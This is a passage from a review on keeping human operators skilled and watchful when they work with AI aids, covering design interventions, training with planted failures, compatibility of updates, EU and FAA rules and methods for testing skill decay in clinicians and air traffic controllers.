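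None of these studies made a trusted aid worse, told people it had become worse and then measured how long they kept following it. It is plausible that reliance on AI becomes a habit, and the accountants' case is consistent with this, but the experiments have shown only factors that might contribute to such a habit. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, likewise conclude that early studies do not establish a lasting decline after the AI is removed.

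### Answering before the advice appears

The simplest way to keep operators thinking is to hide the advice until they have given their own answer. They then practise making the whole judgement each time, and any disagreement with the machine is easy to see.

In *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether the form of advice can reduce overreliance on AI. In three designs, people had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or click to see it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when a recommendation and an explanation appeared straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

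It is doubtful that people also learn more by answering first. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Answering first may therefore protect an operator's existing skill without adding much to it.

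Withholding the software's advice until the person has answered takes more time. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, most of the saving in radiologists' work came from having one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk scans. A hospital could keep that saving and still hide the software's marks until the radiologist has finished her own search, though each reading would take longer. Answering first is harder to arrange during a colonoscopy because the camera keeps moving, and a growth may be out of view by the time the software displays its box.

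An operator who knows that advice is coming can also give a careless first answer. Trattner proposes asking a question that the advice does not answer. Suppose an assistant correctly says that a trial in trained athletes does not show whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. The user can copy that verdict without reading about the trial. Trattner would ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict. One answer is to run it with people who rarely exercise, and the user has to look at the evidence to work that out.

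If Trattner is right, people will learn less from an assistant that is always correct than from one they know to be fallible, because they will check the reliable one less. This difference should disappear when the question forces them to check. The prediction still needs a test with real people, and writing such a question for every scan or patient would be a lot of work.

### Advice that comes late or only on request

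Making people ask for help adds a small effort, which can be enough to stop them from asking automatically. The assistant in *Designing Against Deskilling* gave general guidance by default and a full solution only on request. Among people who had this assistant and no further intervention, fewer than 40% ever requested a full solution. The group as a whole then solved 62% of the test problems alone, compared with 65% among people who had never had the assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

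In Liu's experiments people also had to ask, but a single word was enough to get the answer, and most people used the assistant mainly to get answers. The contrast suggests that what an assistant offers by default is important, but the evidence is weak because the two teams recruited different people and used different problems.

Giving fewer points for answers reached with more help is a cruder method. Some participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full solution. They used the assistant less, but there was no clear drop in their requests for full solutions, and their test scores did not improve. The researchers suggest that the points discouraged people from consulting the assistant at all, but did not help them judge which help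 was worth having.

Refusing to give answers, as the guided school tutor did, also has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites studies in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. It also notes that people can get around the restriction by opening another chatbot. For example, if a hospital gives its residents a tutor that only asks questions, they may use an ordinary assistant on their phones instead.

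Advice on request does not work for warnings, because an operator who has not noticed a problem does not know to ask. Delaying a warning can be just as harmful. In 2002 the conflict alert at Karlsruhe went off 25 seconds before the last moment the Zurich controller could have kept the two aircraft properly apart, so a delay of half a minute would have made it useless. Advice on request and delayed advice suit work in which the operator already knows there is a question to answer, such as a diagnosis that is not urgent.

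### Support without a recommendation

An aid can also give operators facts or direct their attention, and leave them to draw the conclusion. In the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. With nothing to copy, they presumably had to work out the answer from the explanation.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that adding explanations to recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing without making it easier to check.

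An assistant can also ask questions. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had asked them guiding questions tended to do slightly worse at spotting fake news during the conversation (*r* = −0.18) and better on new items afterwards (*r* = 0.29). Only the second correlation was statistically significant, and barely. The researchers also looked at many other kinds of conversation, so at least one such result was likely to turn up by chance. Still, the pattern fits older research on learning, where help that slows people down during practice often leads to better performance later.

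To some extent, software that marks suspicious spots already works without giving a recommendation, since the radiologist still decides what each spot is. But a scan with no marks looks like a clean scan. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, Sánchez reports that the typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working alone, and 39% with the AI switched on. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that cues can weaken the search for anything they don't mark.

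### Feedback on one's own reliance

People may hand too much work to an AI assistant because they do not notice how much they are handing over. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports the main test of this idea, an August 2026 experiment in which 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. After each practice problem, some of them read a short text about how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. The text did not tell them to ask for less help.

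| Group | Practice problems handed over completely | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The researchers had planned to test only for improvement, and both results were significant on that test. On the stricter two-sided test that most studies use, the effect on solving test problems was just short of significant.

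The feedback did not reduce the number of people who asked for at least one complete answer, but it seems to have stopped some of them from asking again. The share who handed over the next problem after handing over one fell from about 70% to 56%. A change like this could help prevent a habit, but the experiment covered only one session.

It is also unclear why the feedback worked. It should have helped people judge their own ability, yet those who received it predicted their test scores no better than the others. Perhaps they asked for less help because the messages reminded them that someone was keeping a record. If so, the effect could wear off as the messages become familiar, as happens with many warnings.

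The feedback seems to have few drawbacks. People who received it did as well during practice as those who had only the assistant, and they reported less mental effort than those who earned points for effort. Giving a radiologist similar feedback would be harder. The assistant in the experiment had a record of every request, but when marks appear on a scan without her asking, there is no record of whether she relied on them. The hospital would have to record her own reading before showing her the marks, at least on a sample of scans. It could then tell her how often she changed a correct reading to match a wrong mark.

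### Help that shrinks as skill grows

Driving instructors intervene less as a learner improves. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do this automatically for people learning to control a vehicle. The system shares the controls with the driver, so it acts as well as advises, but the same principle could apply to advice alone.

An ordinary system of this kind mixes the learner's steering with an expert's, giving the expert a fixed weight α. Proximal State Nudging adds an estimate of how much there is to learn in each situation:

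learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help.

If the learner does equally well with and without help, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach much. If help makes a big difference, the skill is probably just within reach. The system steers the learner towards such situations and then reduces its share of the control to α × (1 − learnability), with learnability scaled between 0 and 1. For example, an expert weight (α) of 0.8 drops to 0.2 where learnability is 0.75.

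Srivastava and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 60 people, ten for each method in each of two tasks. In the racetrack task, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Those who practised with the new system improved their unaided lap time about five times as much as those who practised with the fixed mixture, but people who practised without help improved most. Compared with people who used the new system, those who practised without help also had more than twice as many collisions while practising, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's.

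In the second task, parallel parking, the new system's clearest advantage came when people had to park from an angle they had not practised. People who used the system had fewer collisions during practice than people who practised alone, although those who used the fixed mixture had fewer still.

The experiments did not test whether help should shrink over time. For the human drivers, the researchers estimated learnability in advance from other beginners and kept that estimate fixed for the hour, so the help varied with the situation but not with the individual's progress. Only the simulated learners had estimates that changed as they improved. The researchers did not retest the drivers on a later day.

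A more basic difficulty is that learnability is highest where the learner does much worse without help. Reducing help in those cases is good teaching but bad for whoever depends on the result. A crash in a simulated car hurts no one, but a trainee endoscopist who sees fewer boxes around possible growths in the cases where she needs them will miss more growths. In a clinic, the software could keep drawing the boxes for a supervisor who watches the procedure and steps in before the trainee moves on.

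Gradually reducing the help an aid gives also makes it harder to interpret. When no mark appears, the trainee needs to know whether the software found nothing or withheld the mark so that she would search for herself. If she wrongly assumes it found nothing, the design will have caused the error it was meant to prevent.

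## Training crews to work with AI systems that change

Withholding a system's advice can give operators practice on their own, but only if they know when the advice is being withheld. They must learn to recognise this, notice the system's errors, work without it and take over when it fails. Experts recommend many kinds of training for this, but researchers have tested few. Training is harder when the system adapts, because an update can leave a crew with outdated ideas about where it goes wrong.

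### Teaching what the system can and cannot do

A course on how the system works and where it fails is cheap and easy to organise. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published in December 2025, recommends one. Of the experts who voted, 90% agreed that endoscopists need to understand the basic concepts of AI, and 99% supported education that includes practice with approved systems. Suggested topics include how software learns from data, how to read its accuracy figures and when it becomes unreliable.

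*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar teaching for people who examine hearts with ultrasound, partly as a remedy for deskilling. But learning how software measures a heart doesn't give them practice at measuring one themselves, so a course like this is better suited to preventing misuse of the system than to preserving a skill.

General teaching about AI may not prevent misuse, since errors planted in a language model's advice misled even physicians who had taken an AI literacy course.

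Air traffic controllers pick up more specific knowledge at work. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed British controllers and talked to 12 of them about their tools, some of which warn of possible conflicts. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were not real. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time, but remembered the situations where it had been misleading. Controllers share such experiences with others on their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers check one tool against another and are trained never to rely on tools alone.

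A course could collect these experiences and teach newcomers which situations to double-check. Someone would first have to verify the controllers' accounts, because the researchers recorded what controllers believed about their tools but not whether those beliefs were correct.

### Practice with planted failures

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

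The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they practised on ten faults with the aid. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to check it. It then worked perfectly for one group. For the other, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave the students feedback on which faults they had detected.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

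| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning had almost caught up. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others learned in training. Planting failures in a simulator lets operators learn this lesson without anyone getting hurt.

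What people learned from missed faults did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which people who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid gave no warning. Training therefore has to include both kinds of failure. A radiologist, for example, would need to train on scans with tumours the software had missed and scans on which it had marked harmless spots.

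Operators also have to understand what they see when they check. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it did so after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Reminding these students to check would not have helped, because they needed practice at working out what the readings meant.

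Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than a run of reliable performance does. This suggests that a few planted failures could counteract a long period of correct advice, but they could also make people too suspicious. Mori and colleagues warn of algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. The aid in Bahner's training session missed one fault in five, far more than a hospital would accept in a real product. Instructors should therefore tell crews that the failure rate in the simulator is artificially high.

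Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results of the failure experiments, which Manzey also worked on. Exposure to missed faults made students much less likely to overlook the next one, but some still did, and it did not change how many followed a wrong diagnosis. An organisation that trains its crews this way will still need other protection against wrong advice.

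In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends training airline pilots for partial failures, failures of the sensors that feed the automation, and situations for which no checklist exists. It also suggests surprising pilots, because familiar, repetitive exercises may not reveal their underlying skill. This fits Casner's finding that routine practice with puzzling instrument readings did not help pilots.

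### Scheduled work without the advice

Operators who keep doing a task unaided should lose less of the skill. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator. Pilots should fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when it is safe, considering the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and the aircraft's condition.

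Pilots can also switch off one part of the automation at a time. For example, they might keep automatic thrust control on but fly without the flight director. An AI adviser with several functions would allow the same kind of practice. A controller could turn off the adviser's recommendations but leave its collision warnings on.

Unaided sessions should cover the whole task. The FAA notes that a pilot who takes over just before landing, with the aircraft lined up and prepared, practises handling but very little planning. For a visual approach, it recommends taking over during the descent, when the pilot still has to manage speed, height and changing instructions. Similarly, a radiologist practising without software should read complete scans, most of them clean. If every image contained something suspicious, she would get practice at classifying spots but much less at searching for them.

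Doctors have made similar proposals. In their letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose such sessions for trainee endoscopists, and special teaching on sessile serrated lesions.

Neither letter reports a trial of such sessions. The closest test is Volz's small flight-planning experiment, in which the alternating group performed nearly the same by the end as the students who always worked by hand. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence, and hospitals have no better basis for a quota than airlines do.

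### Rotation between supervising and hands-on work

Some organisations may let AI do the whole job under supervision. Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways controllers might work with AI agents. In one, the agent recommends instructions and the controller decides. In the other, the agent controls the traffic and the controller steps in when its plan looks wrong. Controllers who only supervise would not regularly use all their skills, so the researchers suggest rotating people between roles and keeping up their hands-on work.

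Airlines already face a version of this problem on long flights, which carry extra pilots so the crew can rest. Some pilots on these flights get few chances to fly, and the FAA recommends giving them regular time at the controls.

Rotation may also help people supervise better. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a flight simulation supervised an automated engine-monitoring task while doing other work by hand. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes partway through the experiment. When it became automatic again, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never taken over. The experiment supports using short periods of manual work to restore attention, but it did not test whether rotation preserves a professional skill over years.

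### Drills for disagreement and takeover

Crews need to have a rule in advance for handling conflicting instructions like those the Tupolev's pilots received in 2002. If there is no time for discussion, as with collision-avoidance devices, the rule can be to obey the device. If there is more time, the crew can look for a third source of information, as controllers do when they compare their tools. Drills can teach operators to recognize which situation they are in.

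Airlines have detailed procedures for disagreements and handovers between pilots. One pilot controls the aircraft's path while the other monitors it. The FAA recommends that airlines define when the monitoring pilot should intervene, for example with a two-challenge rule, under which the monitoring pilot takes control after getting no adequate response to two warnings. In a planned handover, the first pilot announces that the other has the controls, the second confirms it, and the first repeats the announcement and checks visually.

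The FAA describes incidents in which one pilot suddenly took over and the other, startled or confused, kept trying to fly, which can leave nobody monitoring. It therefore recommends that pilots practise changing roles as well as handling the aircraft, including expected and unexpected takeovers from automation.

A crew that works with AI would have to adapt these procedures. An AI adviser may stop working without a clear handover, so the drill should include finding out which functions have stopped. The operators also need to agree who will take over the system's work and who will keep watching everything else. The Zurich controller had nobody to share these roles with.

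A second person is a weak safeguard if both people have seen the same advice. Parasuraman and Manzey report in their review that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. In a drill, one radiologist could read a scan with the software's marks hidden, then compare her findings with those of a colleague who had seen the marks. This would teach them more about the software's influence than looking at the marks together.

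*Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) suggests using simulators to create disagreements between endoscopists and AI. The AI would have to be right in some of these cases, because if it were always wrong, endoscopists would learn to overrule it automatically and instructors could not see who trusted it too little.

Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, of training people to interact better with AI. Bahner's experiment is similar, but it used conventional automation and students who worked alone. Drills developed for two pilots may not work as well for a doctor working with software.

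### Training people and machines together

A machine that learns can take part in the training. Human teams sometimes cross-train, which means that members swap jobs to learn what the others need. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah (2013) adapted this method for people and robots in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. A person placed screws and a robot drilled them in, and the two repeatedly swapped roles while training in a virtual environment. When the person drilled, the robot learned the person's preferred order of work.

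In an experiment with 36 people, Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with a more common method, in which the person rewards the robot for good choices. When the participants later worked with a real robot, the cross-trained teams spent 71% more time moving simultaneously than the teams trained with rewards, and the people in them spent 41% less time waiting.

The experiment measured how smoothly people and robots worked together on a known task. According to Procter and Rouncefield, air traffic controllers who know each other's style can coordinate with fewer explicit messages, but they work more formally with unfamiliar colleagues. Similarly, a system that learned a controller's style might make recommendations that are easier to use.

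An adviser that adapts to one person could learn to agree with that person's mistakes. Colleagues would no longer know how it behaved for someone else, so their tips about its weak points would become less useful. A crew that trains with an adaptive system also needs test cases in which the system correctly disagrees with its users.

### What crews need to know after an update

Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, and an update raises this to 940. The new version might still get 890 of the original 900 right, or it might get only 860 of them right and make up the difference on cases the old version got wrong. Overall accuracy would be the same, but the second version would make 40 new errors instead of 10, all in cases where operators had learned to trust the system.

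Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this property compatibility in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

It is 98.9% for the first update and 95.6% for the second. In online experiments, the researchers found that an update could make an AI system more accurate but worsen the results people achieved with it.

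Operators cannot always tell from their own work that a system has changed. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year, of which 40 contain cancer. If her software misses 5% of cancers, it will miss about two of hers a year, or about four if an update doubles that rate. She could not reliably tell the two rates apart within a year even if she learned of every miss, and some would come to light only later. An air traffic controller would notice much sooner if a tool began to raise more false warnings, because these appear during ordinary work, but missed conflicts are too rare for the controller to detect a change in the same way.

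An organisation could therefore keep a fixed set of past cases and run the old and new versions on them before each update. The set should include rare and dangerous cases, since a random sample may contain too few. The cases that only the old version got right would show what has become worse, and instructors could use them for practice. If there are none and the display has not changed, a short notice to the crew may be enough. New errors that could cause serious harm would be a reason to train the crew before switching to the new version, or to reject the update.

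Other changes can require retraining. A new scanner may produce images that the software handles less well, and a change in flight routes may create conflicts missing from the software's training data. Operators returning from a long absence may have missed several updates. A drop in operators' unaided scores or a serious incident would also be a reason to retrain, even if the software has not changed.

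A system that learns continuously has no update date to plan around. The organisation could ask the supplier to freeze it between scheduled releases, or to report when its answers on the fixed cases have changed by more than an agreed amount. Without one of these arrangements, a crew cannot know whether last month's training still applies.

The notice should name the cases that need more checking and any unavailable functions, which the memorandum in Zurich left out. Crews also need to know about improvements, because they may still avoid a tool in situations it now handles well.

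An overall accuracy figure could mislead crews. For example, radiologists who heard only that the mammography program in the Norwegian study had improved might search less carefully for the kind of cancers found between screenings, where the update made almost no difference.

### What the rules require

Much of what regulators and professional societies have written is advice. The FAA's guidance on manual flying does not bind airlines, but it refers to FAA regulations that do. Those regulations require airline pilots to train in several manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, instrument arrivals and departures, and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

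In the UK, air traffic controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation, according to Procter and Rouncefield. They also need separate training and validation for each sector of airspace they control.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published non-binding guidance on machine learning in the form of a concept paper. It separates systems that assist a person from those that work as part of a human-AI team. The paper is mainly for companies seeking approval for their products, so it affects crews mostly through the design of their tools.

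The endoscopy curriculum is also advisory. There were no prospective studies, so Mori and colleagues could not grade the evidence in the usual way and relied on expert opinion. They could not say whether trainees should start with AI immediately or learn the basic skills first, but they recommended that clinics monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after introducing the software.

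The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It originally required companies that supply or use AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The law firm Cooley reports that the change came into force on 27 July 2026.

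The Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design them so that the people in charge of oversight can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of training hours or requires anyone to practise without the system.

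The 2026 amendments delayed both articles without changing their wording. According to Cooley, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU law gives equal protection. In civil aviation, the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to airlines and control centres, but the EU requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

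| Who is covered | What they should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | Train in specified manoeuvres by hand | Binding |
| US airlines | Encourage hand flying on ordinary flights and practise unexpected takeovers | Advice |
| UK air traffic controllers | Control traffic for at least 14 hours a month | Binding |
| European endoscopists | Learn about AI and its biases, and monitor their detection rates | Advice |
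| Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Support the AI literacy of staff | Binding |
| Users of high-risk AI in the EU | Assign trained and competent people to oversee it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of the binding rules in the table requires practice with an AI adviser that fails, although this kind of training has better experimental support than a general course. A hospital in the EU could meet its AI literacy duty with lectures and never test whether its doctors notice when the AI gives a wrong answer.

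### A year's schedule for four controllers

Consider a small control centre where an AI system predicts conflicts and recommends instructions. A crew of four controllers each spend 1,000 hours a year handling live traffic, and the system has two substantial updates a year. The centre also has a simulator. Its training schedule might look like this:

| Activity | Hours per controller | Hours for the crew |
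|---|---|---|
| Live traffic with AI recommendations | 900 | 3,600 |
| Quiet live traffic with recommendations off and the conflict alert on | 100 | 400 |
| Simulator with all advice and alerts off | 12 | 48 |
| Simulator with planted AI failures | 8 | 32 |
| Simulator drills for disagreement and takeover | 8 | 32 |
| Briefing and practice after updates | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 1,032 | 4,128 |

The training takes each controller away from live traffic for 32 hours, or about 3% of their total working time as shown in the table. The centre would need 128 hours of cover a year.

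The conflict alert stays on during live work because passengers should not bear the risk of a training exercise. Controllers therefore get no live practice at noticing conflicts without it, and quiet traffic does not prepare them for a busy shift. A one-hour simulator session each month gives them practice at both noticing conflicts unaided and handling heavy traffic. The monthly interval is a cautious guess, because the rate of loss that Tatel and Ackerman estimated applies to movement skills that people stop using completely. Skill at judging traffic may fade faster, but controllers who still handle traffic with advice keep some practice.

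The planted failures come in four two-hour sessions a year. If each hour contains five traffic problems, a controller works through 40 of them. If the AI fails on one in five, as in Bahner's training session, that makes eight failures. Four should be missed conflicts and four wrong recommendations, because experience with one type may not help with the other.

If the real system fails in one of every 200 conflicts and a controller handles 100 conflicts a year, the controller would meet a real failure about once every two years. The simulator presents eight failures in one year, about as many as the controller would meet in 16 years of real work. The crew should know that the simulator exaggerates the failure rate, but not when the next failure will come.

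The schedule easily meets the British requirement, since 1,000 hours a year is about 83 a month. But the controllers handle live traffic without recommendations for only about eight hours a month. If a regulator required the 14 hours to be worked this way, the 100 hours in the table would have to rise to 168.

At two hours per update, monthly updates would take up 24 hours a year instead of four. The centre might then combine several updates into one, unless a delay would leave a dangerous fault in place.

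These hours are a starting point for the first year. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) lets airlines replace fixed training hours with training based on proficiency, and the centre could do the same once it had results for each controller. A controller who reliably notices conflicts the system misses but keeps accepting wrong recommendations could spend the next year's eight failure hours mostly on wrong recommendations, with an occasional missed conflict to check that the other skill has lasted.

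## How to test whether skill has decayed

A control centre can fit training to each controller only if it can tell a loss of skill from a bad week. Counting mistakes with the aid off is not enough, because harder cases, lapsed attention or chance can also produce a low score.

### Designing the test

The organisation should first name the skill and the failure it guards against. "Reading mammograms" is too broad. If a hospital worries about tumours that its software misses, the skill is finding an unmarked tumour while the software is running. If it worries about outages, the skill is reading complete scans at normal speed with the software off. The FAA requires airlines in its Advanced Qualification Program to base evaluations on a detailed analysis of the job's tasks. The hospital should also decide in advance how large a decline in skill would matter, so that nobody can adjust the standard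 to suit the result.

The test instructions should not reveal what there is to find. Trattner points out that applying a rule when told it applies is different from recognising unprompted that a new case calls for it. A radiologist who knows that a test is about hairline fractures will look for them, which she might not do in routine work.

Baseline testing has to happen before staff start using the aid. Two or three tests over several months are better than one, because they show how much scores vary and whether they were already rising or falling. If the aid is already in use, the hospital can look for unaided readings in its archive or compare its staff with colleagues elsewhere, but neither is as good as testing the same people beforehand.

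Some operators should also go without the aid for a while. An organisation that plans to equip everyone can introduce the aid in stages and draw lots for the order. Suppose unaided detection falls from 30% to 25% at the first clinic to get the software, and from 30% to 28% at a clinic that is still waiting. The best estimate of the software's effect is then a fall of three percentage points, not five. This comparison ends when the last clinic gets the software, so the stages must be far enough apart for a decline to appear.

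Operators then need to work on some cases without the aid, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. Each case should rotate through these conditions, so that one radiologist reads a scan without help, another reads it with correct advice and a third reads it with wrong advice. Otherwise, a low score under wrong advice could just mean that those scans were hard. The wrong advice should include missed findings and false ones, since students in Bahner's study who had learned to watch for one kind of error were no better at catching the other.

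| Score with the aid absent | Score with the aid wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | The operator has become worse at the task itself |
| Steady | Fell | The operator can still do the task but accepts advice too readily |
| Fell | Steady | The operator depends on the aid's prompts, or tries less hard when it is off |

If the score with correct advice falls while the aid has not changed, operators may have begun to ignore good advice.

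It is hard to test how operators respond to wrong advice when errors are as rare as they are at work. If the software is wrong on one scan in 50, a radiologist has to read 1,000 scans to see 20 errors. Researchers therefore plant errors more often, but an operator who notices becomes warier than she is at work. Her response to the first planted error is the best guide to her normal behaviour, but this gives only one result per person, so researchers need many participants.

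The retention interval should match the longest gap the operator is likely to face, counted from the last unaided practice rather than the last day of work. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, suggests 7 to 14 days for a first test of what people keep from working with AI, but adds that such a test does not establish that effects last for months. A test is also practice, so controllers tested after one month and again after six have not gone six months without practice. It is better to randomly assign each controller to either the early test or the late one.

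The last step is to retest after brief practice. Suppose a radiologist found 80% of the tumours in the baseline test and finds 68% now. She practises for an hour without the software, with feedback, and takes another test on new scans. If she scores 79%, she had probably stopped searching the whole scan or needed a reminder of what to look for. If she scores 70%, she has lost skill that will take longer to rebuild. Radiologists who never had the software should do the same practice and retest as a comparison, since practice may raise anyone's score a little.

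The test report should give the score on the first few cases separately from the average, because an operator in an emergency may have no time to regain the skill.

### Live work, recorded cases and simulators

A test on live work has real consequences and the normal mix of cases, but withholding the aid there is an ethical problem. Trattner argues that researchers should not withhold assistance that people would ordinarily be entitled to use in real, high-stakes decisions, and should use simulations or past cases instead.

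Hospitals can measure unaided work without depriving patients of help they would otherwise get. A radiologist can record her own reading before the software's marks appear, so every patient still gets both her reading and the software's. To check whether she reads less carefully when help is coming, the hospital can compare these readings with her readings of a few recorded scans where no help follows. If a hospital has too few devices for every room, it can assign patients to rooms at random. The Yokohama hospital in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* came close to this design, but it distributed patients evenly instead of at random.

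Withholding the aid is easiest to defend while people are uncertain whether it helps. That uncertainty was reasonable for colonoscopy software when studies of routine practice found no benefit, but it became harder to justify for American veterans once detection rose at the clinics that received the software.

Planting errors in advice about real patients or aircraft is far worse than withholding advice, because an operator who accepts the error could harm someone. Researchers can plant errors in recorded cases and simulators if operators agree beforehand to receive advice that may be wrong and learn the correct answers afterwards. Trattner adds that researchers should give necessary corrections without delay, even if this affects the results of a later test, and count them as part of what participants experienced.

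Recorded cases let every operator face the same problems with known answers. They suit radiology well, since reading an old scan is nearly the same task as reading a new one. In colonoscopy they test only part of the skill, because someone else has already steered the camera and decided how long to look behind each fold. Recorded sets also tend to contain far more disease than ordinary work. Testers use such sets to save time, since a set with 40 cancers at the rate found in screening would need about 5,000 scans. However, people search differently when they expect to find something.

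Simulators are better for tasks that unfold over time, such as separating aircraft, and for rare failures. They can also show whether an operator notices that an aid has stopped working. A controller who works well after an instructor announces that the conflict alert is off may still do badly when the alert stops without notice, as it did in Zurich.

In all of these settings, people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. An airline pilot writing in Plane & Pilot says that extensive classroom briefings cover most of the manoeuvres in a yearly check, so pilots are well prepared before the simulator starts. Such a check shows what people can do at their best. Lapses in attention are more likely to appear in routine records, or in test cases that operators agreed to in advance but cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. A controller who scores as well as ever on announced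 tests but has begun to miss things on ordinary shifts probably has a problem with attention or workload.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size reported from Poland. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and they want 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of procedures needed in each period is

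n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820 procedures before the software and 820 after it. Budzyń and colleagues had 795 and 648, which gave them roughly a 75% chance of detecting a true fall of six points.

A single doctor does too few procedures to reach these numbers. In the New Hampshire data used in *Which is the better polyp detection metric* (MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the median endoscopist does about 90 a year, so 820 would take nine years. With 100 procedures in each period, a six-point fall would be statistically significant only about one time in six. The doctor's rate would have to drop from 28.4% to less than 13% for a test of that size to have 80% power. Pooling many doctors provides enough procedures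 to study the software, but it does not show which doctors have declined.

Adding a comparison group makes the conclusion more reliable but requires a larger study. To show that the detection rate fell six percentage points more at clinics with the AI than at clinics still waiting for it, researchers need about 1,700 procedures per group in each period, or 6,800 in total. A simple before-and-after study needs 1,640.

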